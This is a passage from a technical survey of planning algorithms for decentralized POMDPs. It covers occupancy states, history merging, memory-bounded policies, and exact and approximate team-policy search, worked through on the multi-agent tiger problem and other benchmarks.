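ξ(s, θ) = P(state is s, joint history is θ | b₀, d₀, …, dₜ₋₁),

where b₀ is the initial state distribution and each d is a joint decision rule, which gives every agent's action after each of its histories at one step.

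After both agents listen once, the occupancy state is:

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.361 | 0.011 |
| Left | Right | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Right | Left | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Right | Right | 0.011 | 0.361 |

Each entry is 0.5 for the tiger's position, times 0.85 for each correct sound and 0.15 for each wrong one. To find the next occupancy state, the planner applies the rule

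ξ′(s′, (θ, a, o)) = Σ ξ(s, θ) P(s′, o | s, a)

if d prescribes joint action a after history θ, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over states s. If both agents listen again, the probability that the tiger is on the left, agent 1 has heard "left" twice, and agent 2 has heard "left" then "right" is 0.361 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.046. Now suppose agent 1 listens, but agent 2 opens the right-hand door if it heard "left". Both agents heard "left" with probability 0.361 + 0.011 = 0.372, and in that case the game resets. This probability is then split evenly between two tiger positions and four pairs of new sounds, for about 0.047 each.

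The sounds are random, but the update isn't. A planner that knows ξ and chooses d knows ξ′ exactly. The Dec-POMDP becomes a deterministic problem in which the planner starts from b₀, chooses one joint rule per step, and collects the expected reward

R(ξ, d) = Σ ξ(s, θ) R(s, d(θ)),

summed over all states and joint histories. In the table above, if each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard, the expected reward is −12.175, as in the first section. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the best sequence of rules is also an optimal joint policy for the original team.

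Different plans can lead to the same distribution. If either agent opens a door at the first step, every entry becomes 0.125, regardless of which door it opens or what its partner does. Eight of the nine joint actions therefore leave the same problem for the remaining steps, apart from the record of the first action, so the planner has to solve it only once.

The best value is also a convex, piecewise linear function of the occupancy state. The value of any fixed plan for the remaining steps is an average weighted by the probabilities in the occupancy state, so it is linear, and the best value is the maximum of these linear functions. For example, suppose one step is left, no sounds have been heard, and the tiger is on the left with probability p. The expected reward is −2 if both agents listen, 70p − 50 if both open the right door, and 20 − 70p if both open the left. The team should open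 right if p is above 0.686, open left if p is below 0.314, and listen in between. Because of this shape, a planner that has solved the problem for some distributions can bound the value of others, and the search methods in the next section use these bounds.

Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, extend the idea to other reward structures by imagining a trusted third party who plans for all the agents. They prove that, in a suitable representation, the value is still convex for zero-sum games and for games in which one player commits to a strategy first.

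Occupancy states suit planning before the game starts, when the planner knows the whole model and the agents will share little or nothing. During play, as *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) notes, players generally cannot see the occupancy state, and each follows its own part of the plan. The drawback of occupancy states is their size. The tiger table has 2 × 4ᵗ entries after t rounds of listening, or more than two million after ten rounds.

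### Merging histories without loss

An agent that heard "left" then "right" has the same evidence as one that heard "right" then "left", if its partner also listened both times. A planner can give both histories the same future policy. In general, two histories of agent i, θᵢ and θᵢ′, are equivalent for planning if

P(s, θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) = P(s, θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ′)

for every state s and every combination θ₋ᵢ of the other agents' histories. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, every continuation has the same expected value after both histories, so a continuation that is best after one is best after the other. The two histories also stay equivalent if the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation after each. Dibangoye and colleagues credit this kind of merging to Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2009).

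While both tiger agents keep listening, only the number of times each heard "left" matters:

| Rounds of listening | Histories per agent | After merging | Occupancy entries | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 128 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 2,097,152 | 242 |

After three rounds, an agent has 3⁴ = 81 rules to choose from instead of 3⁸ = 6,561.

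Which histories the planner can merge depends on the other agents' policies. Suppose agent 2 listens first, then opens a door if it heard "left", while agent 1 listens twice. The probability that the tiger is now on the left is 0.411 if agent 1 hears "left" then "right", and 0.325 if it hears "right" then "left". The order now matters because agent 1's first sound is evidence of what agent 2 heard, and so of whether the game has reset. A planner therefore has to check for equivalence at each occupancy state. It can merge more histories by also combining those whose distributions are only similar, but the resulting policy may be worse.

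### When short summaries stay optimal

The structure of some problems guarantees in advance that a short summary is enough. The two robots in the earlier section, which cannot affect each other's movements or observations, each need only their current position and the time. If they start independently, the joint distribution of their positions is the product of one distribution per robot. On a ten-by-ten grid, storing it this way takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. *Exploiting Separability in Multiagent Planning with Continuous-State MDPs* reports that planning with occupancy states scales much better when the optimal value function is separable.

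Another useful structure is one-sided sharing, in which one agent sees everything its partner sees and does, and so knows its partner's history. Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet study teams of this kind in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, the occupancy state reduces to a distribution over beliefs with one-sided sharing, to a single belief if all actions and observations are public, and to just the state if everyone sees the state.

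A broader condition is that the problem is *quasi-classical*, meaning that if one agent's action can affect what another agent sees, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it acted. The tiger problem with the slow radio meets this condition. It would not if the radio took two steps, because agent 1 might hear a meaningless sound because agent 2 had just opened a door, without knowing what agent 2 had heard before opening it.

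*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that also choose what to tell each other, with a penalty for communicating. It shows that these problems are intractable in general without the quasi-classical condition. When that condition holds, and further conditions ensure that the extra communication preserves it, the paper converts the problem into one where the common-information belief doesn't depend on the strategies. For several types of problem, this gives algorithms with *quasi-polynomial* running time, which grows faster than polynomial time but far more slowly than exponential time. The result applies only if the agents already share some information, so it doesn't help the tiger team without a radio.

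### Finite windows and filter stability

In a game with no fixed end, even merged histories can grow without limit. The simplest remedy is to let each agent remember only its last ℓ observations and actions, but the agent can then lose useful information. For example, an agent that heard "left", "left" and then "right" believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door, but if it remembers only the last two sounds, it gives each door 0.5. A longer window doesn't remove the problem, because old sounds are as informative as new ones while the tiger stays put. If the sounds inside the window cancel out, the agent loses whatever it had learned before them.

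Windows work when old observations stop mattering, a property called *filter stability*. If a process is stable, the beliefs of two observers who start out disagreeing converge as they receive the same observations. For example, suppose a tiger switches doors with probability 0.45 at every step. If two observers give the left door probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these become 0.54 and 0.46 after one step, so the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size. A new sound can widen the gap again. If the beliefs are 0.01 and 0.1 and both observers hear "left", they become 0.05 and 0.39.

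Sang and Maheshwari give an example in which all players hear the same noisy signal about a hidden state. They multiply the shrinkage from the state's movement by the largest ratio between the probabilities that two states give to the same signal. If the product α is below 1, information older than ℓ steps has an effect of at most αˡ. For the moving tiger, α = 0.1 × 0.85/0.15 ≈ 0.57. If the tiger switched with probability 0.3, α would be about 2.3, and this test would not guarantee stability. A more accurate signal makes the test harder to pass because it can widen the gap more. Some earlier guarantees instead require observations that are informative enough to reveal the state.

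Their main result covers games with any rewards and a discount factor δ. The players solve a smaller game in which they see only windows of length ℓ, then use its equilibrium in the original game. Three quantities measure what the windows lose:

- f(ℓ) is the largest error in the belief based on common information.
- fᵢ(ℓ) is the largest error in player i's own belief about the state and the other players' private information.
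- g(ℓ) is the largest change in the odds of what the players share next if they forget old private information.

The errors are *total variation distances*, meaning the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If all three fall to zero as ℓ grows, and the common-information belief doesn't depend on the strategies, no player can gain more than

ε(ℓ) = [2r/(1 − δ)²] × [4f(ℓ) + 4δg(ℓ) + max fᵢ(ℓ)]

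by deviating, where r is the largest possible size of a single reward. The maximum is over players.

The bound, 2ξ + κ, combines two kinds of error. A joint policy's value in the smaller game differs from its value in the original game by at most ξ, and a player facing opponents who use windows could gain at most κ by remembering everything. The ξ is doubled because comparing the player's equilibrium policy with a deviation involves two values, and both may be wrong.

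For the moving tiger, assume that the players hear the sounds publicly and that any private signals are drawn afresh at each step, as in Sang and Maheshwari's example. Then f and fᵢ are at most αˡ, and g is 0. With rewards between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.9, the bound is about 1,000 × 0.57ˡ:

| Window length | Largest possible gain from deviating, according to the bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
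| 13 | 0.6 |

Total rewards in this game lie between −10 and 10, so no deviation could gain more than 20, and the bound for a window of 5 is useless. The bound for 13 is informative, but the smaller, finite game may still be impractical to solve. If each player also remembers 13 private signals, each with two possible values, a rule has to cover 8,192 cases, and with three actions the number of possible rules has 3,909 digits. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one, which matters for a team.

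### Fixed memory

Instead of a window, an agent with a fixed amount of memory can keep a small internal state and update it after each observation. In the tiger problem, the agent could add one to a counter for each "left" and subtract one for each "right". While both agents listen, the counter keeps all the useful information. If the agent opens a door whenever the counter reaches 2 or −2, the counter needs only five values. A window of two sounds has four possible contents, but they are the same after "left, left, right" as after "right, left, right". The counter can mislead the agent after its partner opens a door, because the old sounds are then worthless and the agent doesn't know it.

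In *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Yang and Doan (2026) give each agent one memory for shared information and another for its private information. They study *potential games*, in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its policy. Team problems are a special case. All agents repeatedly adjust their policies at the same time. After T rounds, the average gain available from deviating is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a fixed error caused by the limited memory.

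The fixed error depends on d, the largest total variation distance between the belief given all the common information and the belief given only the shared memory. When d is small, the error is roughly proportional to √d. The error also contains a factor at least as large as the number of situations an agent's memory can distinguish, so more memory can reduce d but make the rest of the bound larger.

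Yang and Doan tested fixed memory on the tiger problem, a shared communication channel and a food-gathering task, and found that it consistently did better than using only the current observation. They trained neural networks with a different algorithm, so the theorem doesn't directly cover these experiments. A fixed memory is a reasonable choice when the game is long and the exact summaries are too large. The designer still has to decide what the memory should keep or search for a good policy of that size, which a later section covers.

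## Computing an optimal policy for a team

Teammates share the same goal and will follow any plan they are given, so finding their best joint policy is purely a computational problem. There are soon too many joint policies to check them all, so exact methods must find the best one by examining only a small fraction. Some build policy trees backwards from the last step. Others search forwards from the first step, or treat the game as a single-agent problem over occupancy states.

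### Building trees from the last step

The dynamic programming algorithm that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2004 starts with trees of a single action and makes them one level deeper in each round. For two agents, a round works as follows:

1. For each agent, build every tree that has any action at the root and any of the current trees after each observation. An agent with |Q| trees now has |A| × |Q|^|O|.
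2. Compute the value of every pair of new trees from every state:
v(s, q₁, q₂) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′, o | s, a) v(s′, q₁ᵒ, q₂ᵒ).
Here a is the joint action at the two roots, q₁ᵒ and q₂ᵒ are the subtrees that the agents follow after joint observation o, and the sum runs over s′ and o.
3. Remove a tree of agent 1 if, for every belief about the state and agent 2's tree, some other tree of agent 1 does at least as well. Do the same for agent 2, and keep alternating until nothing more can go.

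When the trees are as deep as the horizon, the planner picks the pair with the highest value at the initial state distribution.

The test in step 3 is a linear program. It looks for the belief b at which tree q has the largest lead ε over its rivals, so it maximises ε subject to

Σ b(s, p) v(s, q, p) ≥ Σ b(s, p) v(s, q′, p) + ε

for every other tree q′, where p runs over the partner's trees. If the largest possible ε is zero or less, the planner can remove q. Bernstein and colleagues also describe the test from the other side. A tree fails it exactly when some lottery over the other trees does at least as well in every state and against every tree of the partner.

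In the tiger problem, the planner keeps all three one-step trees, because each is a best response to a partner who does the same thing. The next round builds 3 × 3² = 27 trees per agent. In one of them, the agent opens the left door, then listens if it hears "left" and opens the right door if it hears "right". Sounds are random after a door opens, so this tree is worth the same as tossing a coin between "open left, then listen" and "open left, then open right". The planner can remove it, along with 11 others in which the second action depends on a random sound. The round after that builds 3 × 15² = 675 trees instead of 2,187.

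The other 15 trees all survive, including one that listens and then opens the door it heard the tiger behind. This is a good response to a partner who is about to open the tiger's door, because the team loses less if both agents open it than if only one does. No sensible partner would choose that door, but the test has to cover every belief.

Removing trees never lowers the best expected reward a team can achieve. A tree is removed only if a lottery over other trees earns at least as much on average, whatever state the game has reached and whatever tree the partner is about to follow. If the best joint policy uses a removed tree, the planner can replace it with a single tree from the lottery without lowering the expected reward, because a team never needs to randomise. When agents have different rewards, the same rule can remove equilibria, as a later section explains.

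Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on a shared broadcast channel. Two nodes each hold at most one message, and the team earns 1 whenever exactly one of them sends. If both send, the messages collide. After each step, each node gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. After a successful transmission, one node's buffer refills with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1. When both buffers start full, the best joint policy over four steps earns 3.89 out of a possible 4.

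On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, a brute-force version finished three rounds and the algorithm finished four. After the fourth round, about 330 trees remained for each node, about 1% of the 32,768 that brute force would have built. A fifth round would have built about 218,000 trees per node from these, and the table of values for all pairs of trees would have had more than 200 billion entries.

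The remaining trees contain an optimal plan for any initial state distribution, which is useful if the planner does not know where the game will start. If the planner does know, most of the computation goes into situations that will never arise.

### Searching from the first step

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA*, a paper first presented in 2005, start from the known initial distribution instead. They adapt A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. Their search works with partial joint policies, which fix what every agent does for the first t steps, and gives each one an upper bound:

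F = expected reward over the first t steps + H.

H is the value of the remaining steps in an easier game where the agents know more than they do in the real one. Extra knowledge cannot lower a team's value, so F is never below the value of the best way to complete the policy. The search keeps a list of partial policies, takes the one with the highest F, extends it by one step in every possible way and puts the results back on the list. When a complete joint policy has the highest F, it is optimal, because no other policy on the list can lead to a value above that F.

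The table shows the first expansion for the tiger problem over three steps, using three different easier games. With full observation, the agents see the tiger and earn 20 at each remaining step. With shared sounds, they compare sounds before every move. With a one-step delay, they learn each other's sounds one step late, as with the slow radio in the last section. Oliehoek and colleagues study the last two as upper bounds for this kind of search.

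| First joint action | Number of such actions | Reward | F, full observation | F, shared sounds | F, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 38 | 13.0 | 8.8 |
| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 25 | −4.2 | −19 |
| One listens, one opens | 4 | −46 | −6 | −35.2 | −50 |
| They open different doors | 2 | −100 | −60 | −89.2 | −104 |

The best joint policy has a value of 5.19, so the search can skip any branch whose upper bound is lower. The bound that assumes full observation rules out six of the nine branches, and either of the tighter bounds rules out eight.

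With the full-observation bound, the search extends the three remaining branches by 81 pairs of rules each. It then drops the branches in which the agents open a door together at the first step, since their best continuation has a bound of −15 − 2 + 20 = 3, which is below 5.19. Of the 81 pairs that follow listening, only the 16 in which neither agent opens a door it has just heard the tiger behind have a bound above 5.19. Each of the 16 has 6,561 possible last steps, so the search evaluates 9 + 243 + 104,976 = 105,228 policies, complete and partial. This is the number that Szer and colleagues report, about 2% of all joint policies.

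The search was also tried with a tighter bound. This bound is the value of a game in which the tiger's position is revealed once, after the steps already fixed, and the rest is solved exactly with a smaller search of the same kind. Opening a door together then has a bound of 3 from the start, which saves 162 evaluations. The saving is tiny because nearly all the work is in the last step.

On the four-step tiger problem, the search with full observation evaluated 945 million policies and took several hours. It was apparently the first general method to solve the problem at that horizon. It needs little memory because it can discard any complete policy that isn't the best so far, and its list never held more than about 20,000 entries. It also finds good policies long before it can prove them optimal. On the four-step broadcast channel, it found the best policy within minutes.

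### Deciding one action at a time

Two improvements to the search raised the longest horizon solved for the tiger problem from four steps to six. In 2009, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan reached five steps by merging equivalent histories during the search. In 2011, Spaan and colleagues reached six by generating only the most promising extension of a partial policy at first, and adding others when needed.

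In 2023, Koops, Jansen and colleagues, in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A*, for Dec-POMDPs*, reached horizon twelve. Their search decides one action at a time, for one agent after one history. Suppose both tiger agents have listened once and two steps remain. The first decision is what agent 1 does after hearing "left". If the easier game lets the agents compare their first sounds once and never again, the bounds are:

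- 8.8 if agent 1 listens again
- 7.2 if it opens the right door
- −17.3 if it opens the left door

The third option is below 5.19, so the search drops it, along with 27 of the 81 pairs of rules for this step. The older search would have generated all 27 and bounded each one. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* compares the sizes of the two search trees without merging. At the third step, the older search generates 6,561 extensions of a single partial policy, while the new one can complete the step after generating 24. The new tree is much deeper, though, so a loose bound would make the search go back and forth between many partial policies.

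The method therefore also depends on its bound. Koops and colleagues compute it by running the same search on the shorter game that begins after the agents have shared their sounds. They can stop this search early because the highest bound on its list is already a valid upper bound. In their experiments, they stop it after 200 expansions. In their main setting, the agents share at most their first three joint observations. A tiger team will usually have opened a door since hearing those sounds, so sharing them adds little to the team's value and the bound stays close to the true value. Sharing everything gives a much looser bound. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* puts the ten-step value at 60.5 for a tiger team that shares all its sounds and 15.2 for one that shares none.

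Merging histories matters at least as much. With it, the program solved the eight-step tiger problem in two seconds instead of 56 minutes.

The 2026 paper calls this the state-of-the-art exact method and extends it to teams whose ability to communicate depends on the state and their actions. Over eight steps, its version of the tiger problem with occasional communication has a value of 27.2, compared with 12.2 without communication and 47.7 with constant sharing.

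A search that is too slow to finish can still produce a useful upper bound. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) computes such bounds for long games by revealing the state at regular intervals. Suppose a tiger team plays for six steps and learns the tiger's position once, after the third. It can earn 5.19 in the first three steps, and 16 in the last three by opening the treasure door and then listening twice. This gives a bound of 21.2, while the true optimum is 10.4. Revealing the tiger's position after every step would give a bound of 98. For a box-pushing problem with up to 100 steps, the paper's bounds are within about 1% of the value of policies found with an approximate version of the search, which the next section covers. Koops (2025) presents the exact and approximate searches together in a thesis.

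### Value iteration over occupancy states

Multi-agent A* bounds each partial policy separately. A planner that works with occupancy states can use the convexity of the value function to apply results from one plan to others.

The basic method comes from single-agent planning. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, first presented in 2004, keep a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief and explore only beliefs that the agent can reach from the start. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as MDPs*, carry this over to teams by replacing the belief with the occupancy state. The planner repeats these steps:

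1. Start from the initial occupancy state and choose the joint rule that looks best according to the upper bound.
2. Compute the next occupancy state and choose again, until the last step or until the two bounds are close enough.
3. Go back through the same occupancy states in reverse order. At each one, raise the lower bound and reduce the upper bound, using the improved bounds for the step after it.
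4. Stop when the bounds at the start differ by less than a chosen error ε. The joint policy behind the lower bound is then within ε of the best.

The lower bound is a collection of linear functions, each of which gives the value of one plan from any occupancy state. The upper bound is a collection of occupancy states, each with a known upper bound on its value. Suppose a tiger team has one step left and has heard nothing, and the planner has solved two cases. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the value is −2, and if it is certainly on the left, the value is 20. The planner now needs bounds for the case where the tiger is on the left with probability 0.8. The best plan for the second case, in which both agents open the right-hand door, earns 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−50) = 6 in expectation, which is a lower bound. The new case is also a mixture of the two solved cases, with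 weights 0.4 and 0.6, so by convexity its value is at most 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 20 = 11.2. The value therefore lies between 6 and 11.2, and the true value is 6.

Choosing the joint rule in step 1 takes a lot of computation, because the number of joint rules grows doubly exponentially with the time step. Dibangoye and colleagues avoid listing them all by merging equivalent histories and using mixed-integer linear programs, which optimise over yes-or-no choices. The occupancy state can still become too large. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) note in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* that in practice the method also relies on a sliding window of recent history, and that the window has to be small.

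The occupancy-state method does best on problems of medium length where a small error is acceptable. Koops and colleagues compared their exact search with published results for this method. On box pushing, a Mars rover problem and two grid problems, the occupancy-state method came within 0.01 of the optimum at horizon ten, a horizon their own search could not reach. On the broadcast channel with 100 steps, the occupancy-state method took 473 seconds and the exact search took 37.

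### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, make the expensive choice cheaper by splitting it up. The planner first fixes agent 1's rule for the current step, then agent 2's, and so on. This loses nothing, because the maximum over pairs of rules equals the maximum over agent 1's rules of the maximum over agent 2's:

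max over (d₁, d₂) of Q(ξ, d₁, d₂) = max over d₁ of [max over d₂ of Q(ξ, d₁, d₂)].

The planner picks agent 1's rule first and uses it when picking agent 2's, but during play the agents still act simultaneously and agent 2 never sees agent 1's action. Between the two choices, the planner tracks an occupancy state that also includes agent 1's action. Peralez and colleagues prove that the best value is still convex in this larger state, so the same bounds apply.

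The linear functions reduce the computation because, for a given function, the best action after one of an agent's histories does not depend on its actions after the others. The planner can therefore choose an action for each history separately. After two rounds of listening, each agent in the tiger problem has four histories. Choosing among three actions for each history takes 12 comparisons per agent, or 24 in all, for each stored function. A full search over pairs of rules would take 6,561 comparisons.

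A single function is not enough because it assumes a fixed plan for the agents who choose later. In the one-step tiger problem, suppose the planner has stored only the function in which agent 2 opens the left door. Agent 1's best choice is then to open the left door too, which gives an expected reward of −15. The planner finds the optimum of −2 only after it adds the function in which agent 2 listens. Each choice takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored functions, but both can grow exponentially with the horizon, so the problem remains hard in the worst case.

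Peralez and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with joint and with one-at-a-time choices, for up to an hour on one processor core. The algorithm stores one linear function per step and explores partly at random. It eventually reaches any required accuracy but cannot detect when it has done so. On box pushing with 100 steps, the one-at-a-time version found a policy worth 2,366, compared with 1,895 for the joint version. With five tiger agents, the joint version ran out of time at four steps, while the one-at-a-time version returned policies for up to ten. With seven recycling robots, the joint version could not finish even two steps.

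### Exact results so far

The optimal values for the two-agent tiger problem are now known up to horizon twelve:

| Horizon | Optimal value | First solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | Within reach of brute force |
| 3 | 5.19 | Within reach of brute force |
| 4 | 4.80 | 2005 |
| 5 | 7.03 | 2009 |
| 6 | 10.38 | 2011 |
| 7 | 9.99 | 2023 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 2023 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 2023 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 2023 |
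| 11 | 17.41 | 2023 |
| 12 | 20.76 | 2023 |

An extra step sometimes lowers the value because the team must act at every step, and even listening loses 2. From horizon six onwards, each value is exactly 5.19 more than the value for a horizon three steps shorter. An optimal team can therefore carry out the three-step plan from the first section, forget everything it heard, and follow the best plan for the remaining steps.

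This pattern can be used to check results for longer games. After the three-step plan, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so a team can always use that plan first and add 5.19 to what it earns in the remaining steps. Three rounds of it followed by the best eleven-step plan earn 32.98 over 20 steps. Peralez and colleagues list 30.37 for their own method at that horizon and 28.75 for heuristic search value iteration, so neither figure can be the optimum. Their five-agent results have a similar gap, with 3.84 over four steps but −5.43 over eight. If the five-agent game resets like the original, repeating the four-step plan would earn 7.68. The method is guaranteed to get close to the optimum eventually, but that guarantee gives little information about how close it is after an hour.

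For proven optima, the most complete comparison is still the one by Koops and colleagues from 2023. They gave their search and the best earlier version of multi-agent A* one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table shows the longest horizon that each solved:

| Problem | Earlier search | Koops and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 12 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 7 | 6 |
| Firefighting, four houses | 3 | 4 |
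| Small grid, two observations | 4 | 6 |
| Three-by-three grid | 5 | 6 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 5 |
| Mars rovers | 4 | 9 |
| Recycling robots | 80 | 1,500 |
| Broadcast channel | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hotel | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The new search needed settings chosen for the particular problem to reach horizon 5 on box pushing and 2,000 on the broadcast channel.

The horizons in the last three rows are so long because the number of histories left after merging stays constant on those problems, so an extra step adds little work. In firefighting with three houses, by contrast, no histories can be merged at horizon five, and the new search runs into this difficulty repeatedly because it solves many shorter games to compute its bounds.

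The Mars problem shows the value of computing bounds only when the search needs them. Each rover has six actions and eight possible observations, so the one-step-delay bound involves up to 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, pairs of rules for a single situation. The earlier search could not compute that bound at any horizon, so it used the full-observation bound, which was too loose for it to solve the problem beyond four steps.

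## Finding good team policies when optimal ones are out of reach

The exact search in the last section solved the tiger problem for up to twelve steps and box pushing for up to five. Approximate methods handle 100 steps on the same problems, often within minutes, but without proof that the resulting policies are optimal. Most of them reduce computation by changing one agent's policy at a time or by considering only policies that need little memory.

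### One agent at a time

Joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), a method by Nair and colleagues, improves one agent's policy at a time. It gives every agent a starting policy, often a random one, then computes a best response for each agent in turn and repeats the cycle until no agent can improve.

As the first section explained, each best response is the solution of a POMDP whose hidden state includes whatever the other agents remember. That state stays small if their memory does. If the partner in the tiger problem keeps only the counter from −2 to 2 described earlier, there are 2 × 5 = 10 combinations of tiger position and partner's memory, however long the game lasts. You, Schutz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*, use a POMDP of this kind, which for two agents has the probabilities

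P(s′, n′, o₁ | s, n, a₁) = Σ P(s′, o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, ψ(n)).

Here n is the partner's memory, ψ(n) is the action it takes when its memory is n, and the sum runs over the partner's observations o₂ that change its memory from n to n′. Suppose the tiger is on the left, the partner's counter is at 1, and both agents listen. With probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, agent 1 hears "left" and the counter moves to 2, so the partner will open the right-hand door next. Agent 1 can't see the counter, but it can compute from its belief over the ten cases how likely the partner is to open a door.

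No update can lower the team's reward, because an agent can always keep its current policy. With a finite horizon there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the search ends at a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium it finds depends on the starting policies, as a one-step game from Sinha and colleagues shows:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 2 | −10 |
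| Agent 1 plays b | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both agents start by playing a with probability 0.9. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so it switches to always playing a. Agent 2 then does the same, and the search stops at a reward of 2. If both had started by playing a with probability 0.1, the search would have reached 6.

Restarting from other random policies helps in a game this small. Agent 1 chooses a whenever agent 2 plays a with probability above 4/7. If that probability is initially drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a single start leads to the poor equilibrium 43% of the time, and five starts all fail 1.4% of the time. But if a larger problem contained ten independent choices like this one, a single random start would get all ten right with probability about 0.4%.

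### Weighting lucky outcomes more at first

Sinha and colleagues change the search in two ways to avoid poor equilibria, and call the result risk-seeking conservative policy iteration. The first change replaces the expected reward with

(1/λ) log E[e^(λX)],

where X is the reward and λ is a positive number. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, and the formula approaches the ordinary average as λ goes to zero. In the game above, with λ = 1 and agent 2 playing a with probability 0.9, action a is worth log(0.9e² + 0.1e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.9 and action b is worth log(0.9e⁻¹⁰ + 0.1e⁶) ≈ 3.7. Agent 1 now chooses b, agent 2 follows, and the search reaches 6. Any λ above about 0.55 has this effect.

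The formula treats a partner's choice, which the team can change, the same way as a chance event, which it can't. In the tiger problem, opening the right-hand door together at the first step gives 20 or −50 with equal probability. With λ = 1, the formula values this at about 19.3, so the team would open a door without listening. Sinha and colleagues therefore reduce λ steadily to zero and keep updating with the true expected reward until nothing changes.

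The second change makes the updates gradual by mixing the old policy with the improved one, in proportions 1 − α and α. A full switch would usually make the policy deterministic, and then some situations would never arise. For example, if an agent never enters its second memory state, changing its actions in that state doesn't affect the reward, so the search has no basis for improving them. With a fixed λ, the weighted value never falls, and the policies converge to a point where no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step.

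In the experiments, each agent sees its latest observation and has two memory states. Sinha and colleagues tested reduced versions of the method over 100 steps:

- On the tiger problem, the full method earned 120.3, and gradual updates alone earned 91.9. Both versions without gradual updates earned −200, the same as always listening.
- On box pushing, the full method earned 2,352, and the best reduced version earned 771.
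- On the Mars rover problem, gradual updates alone earned 178.6, but one of the versions without them earned 249.3, close to the full method's 252.6.

The combination was therefore essential for box pushing but added little on the Mars problem. The reduced versions used the settings chosen for the full method, so some might do better with settings tuned for them. Sinha and colleagues also tuned α and the starting λ separately for each problem and reported the best of five random starts.

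More memory helps much more on some problems than on others. These are the results over 100 steps:

| Memory states per agent | Tiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.0 | 2,228.6 | 252.6 |
| 2 | 120.3 | 2,352.2 | 252.0 |
| 3 | 145.1 | 2,410.7 | 253.9 |
| 4 | 152.0 | 2,421.3 | not tested |

An agent with one memory state remembers only its latest observation and the step number. This is enough for a good plan in box pushing, where two robots earn 10 for each small box they push to the goal area and 100 for a large box they must push together. Each robot moves forward if the space ahead is empty, turns towards the large box when it sees the other robot, and pushes when it sees the box. The position then resets and the cycle repeats. The tiger problem requires more memory because an agent needs to combine at least two sounds. The section on testing discusses whether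 the large benchmarks are hard enough.

Policies with a small memory can also beat policies based on longer histories when the planner searches the latter less well. Over 20 steps of the tiger problem, a policy with three memory states earned 31.6, while two history-based methods earned 28.8 and 29.1. All three earned less than the 32.98 that a team gets by repeating known optimal plans.

### Keeping a few policy trees

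Seuken and Zilberstein introduced memory-bounded dynamic programming in 2007. It builds policy trees from the last step backwards, like the exact algorithm of 2004, but keeps at most W trees per agent after each round. To choose them, it simulates a simple policy from the start of the game, such as a random policy or one with access to the true state, and records the resulting beliefs about the state. For each belief, it keeps the pair of trees with the highest value.

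Each round builds the same number of trees per agent, |A| × W^|O|, so the running time grows linearly with the horizon. On the broadcast channel, the algorithm reached a horizon of 100,000 within 24 hours. Its value of 90.29 over 100 steps is below the 90.76 that Koops and colleagues list for both a policy and an upper bound, though it looked optimal at the time.

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of observations, so problems with many observations are still out of reach. With two actions, five observations and W = 5, a round has to evaluate 39 million pairs of trees. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012; first presented in 2007) reduces this number by planning only for the most likely observations. For box pushing, with four actions, five observations and W = 3, a full round would build 972 trees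 per agent. Planning for only the three most likely observations reduces this to 108. The planner then fills in each missing branch with whichever stored subtree works best.

They prove that ignoring observations in this way lowers the value by at most

T² × (1 − ε) × (R_max − R_min),

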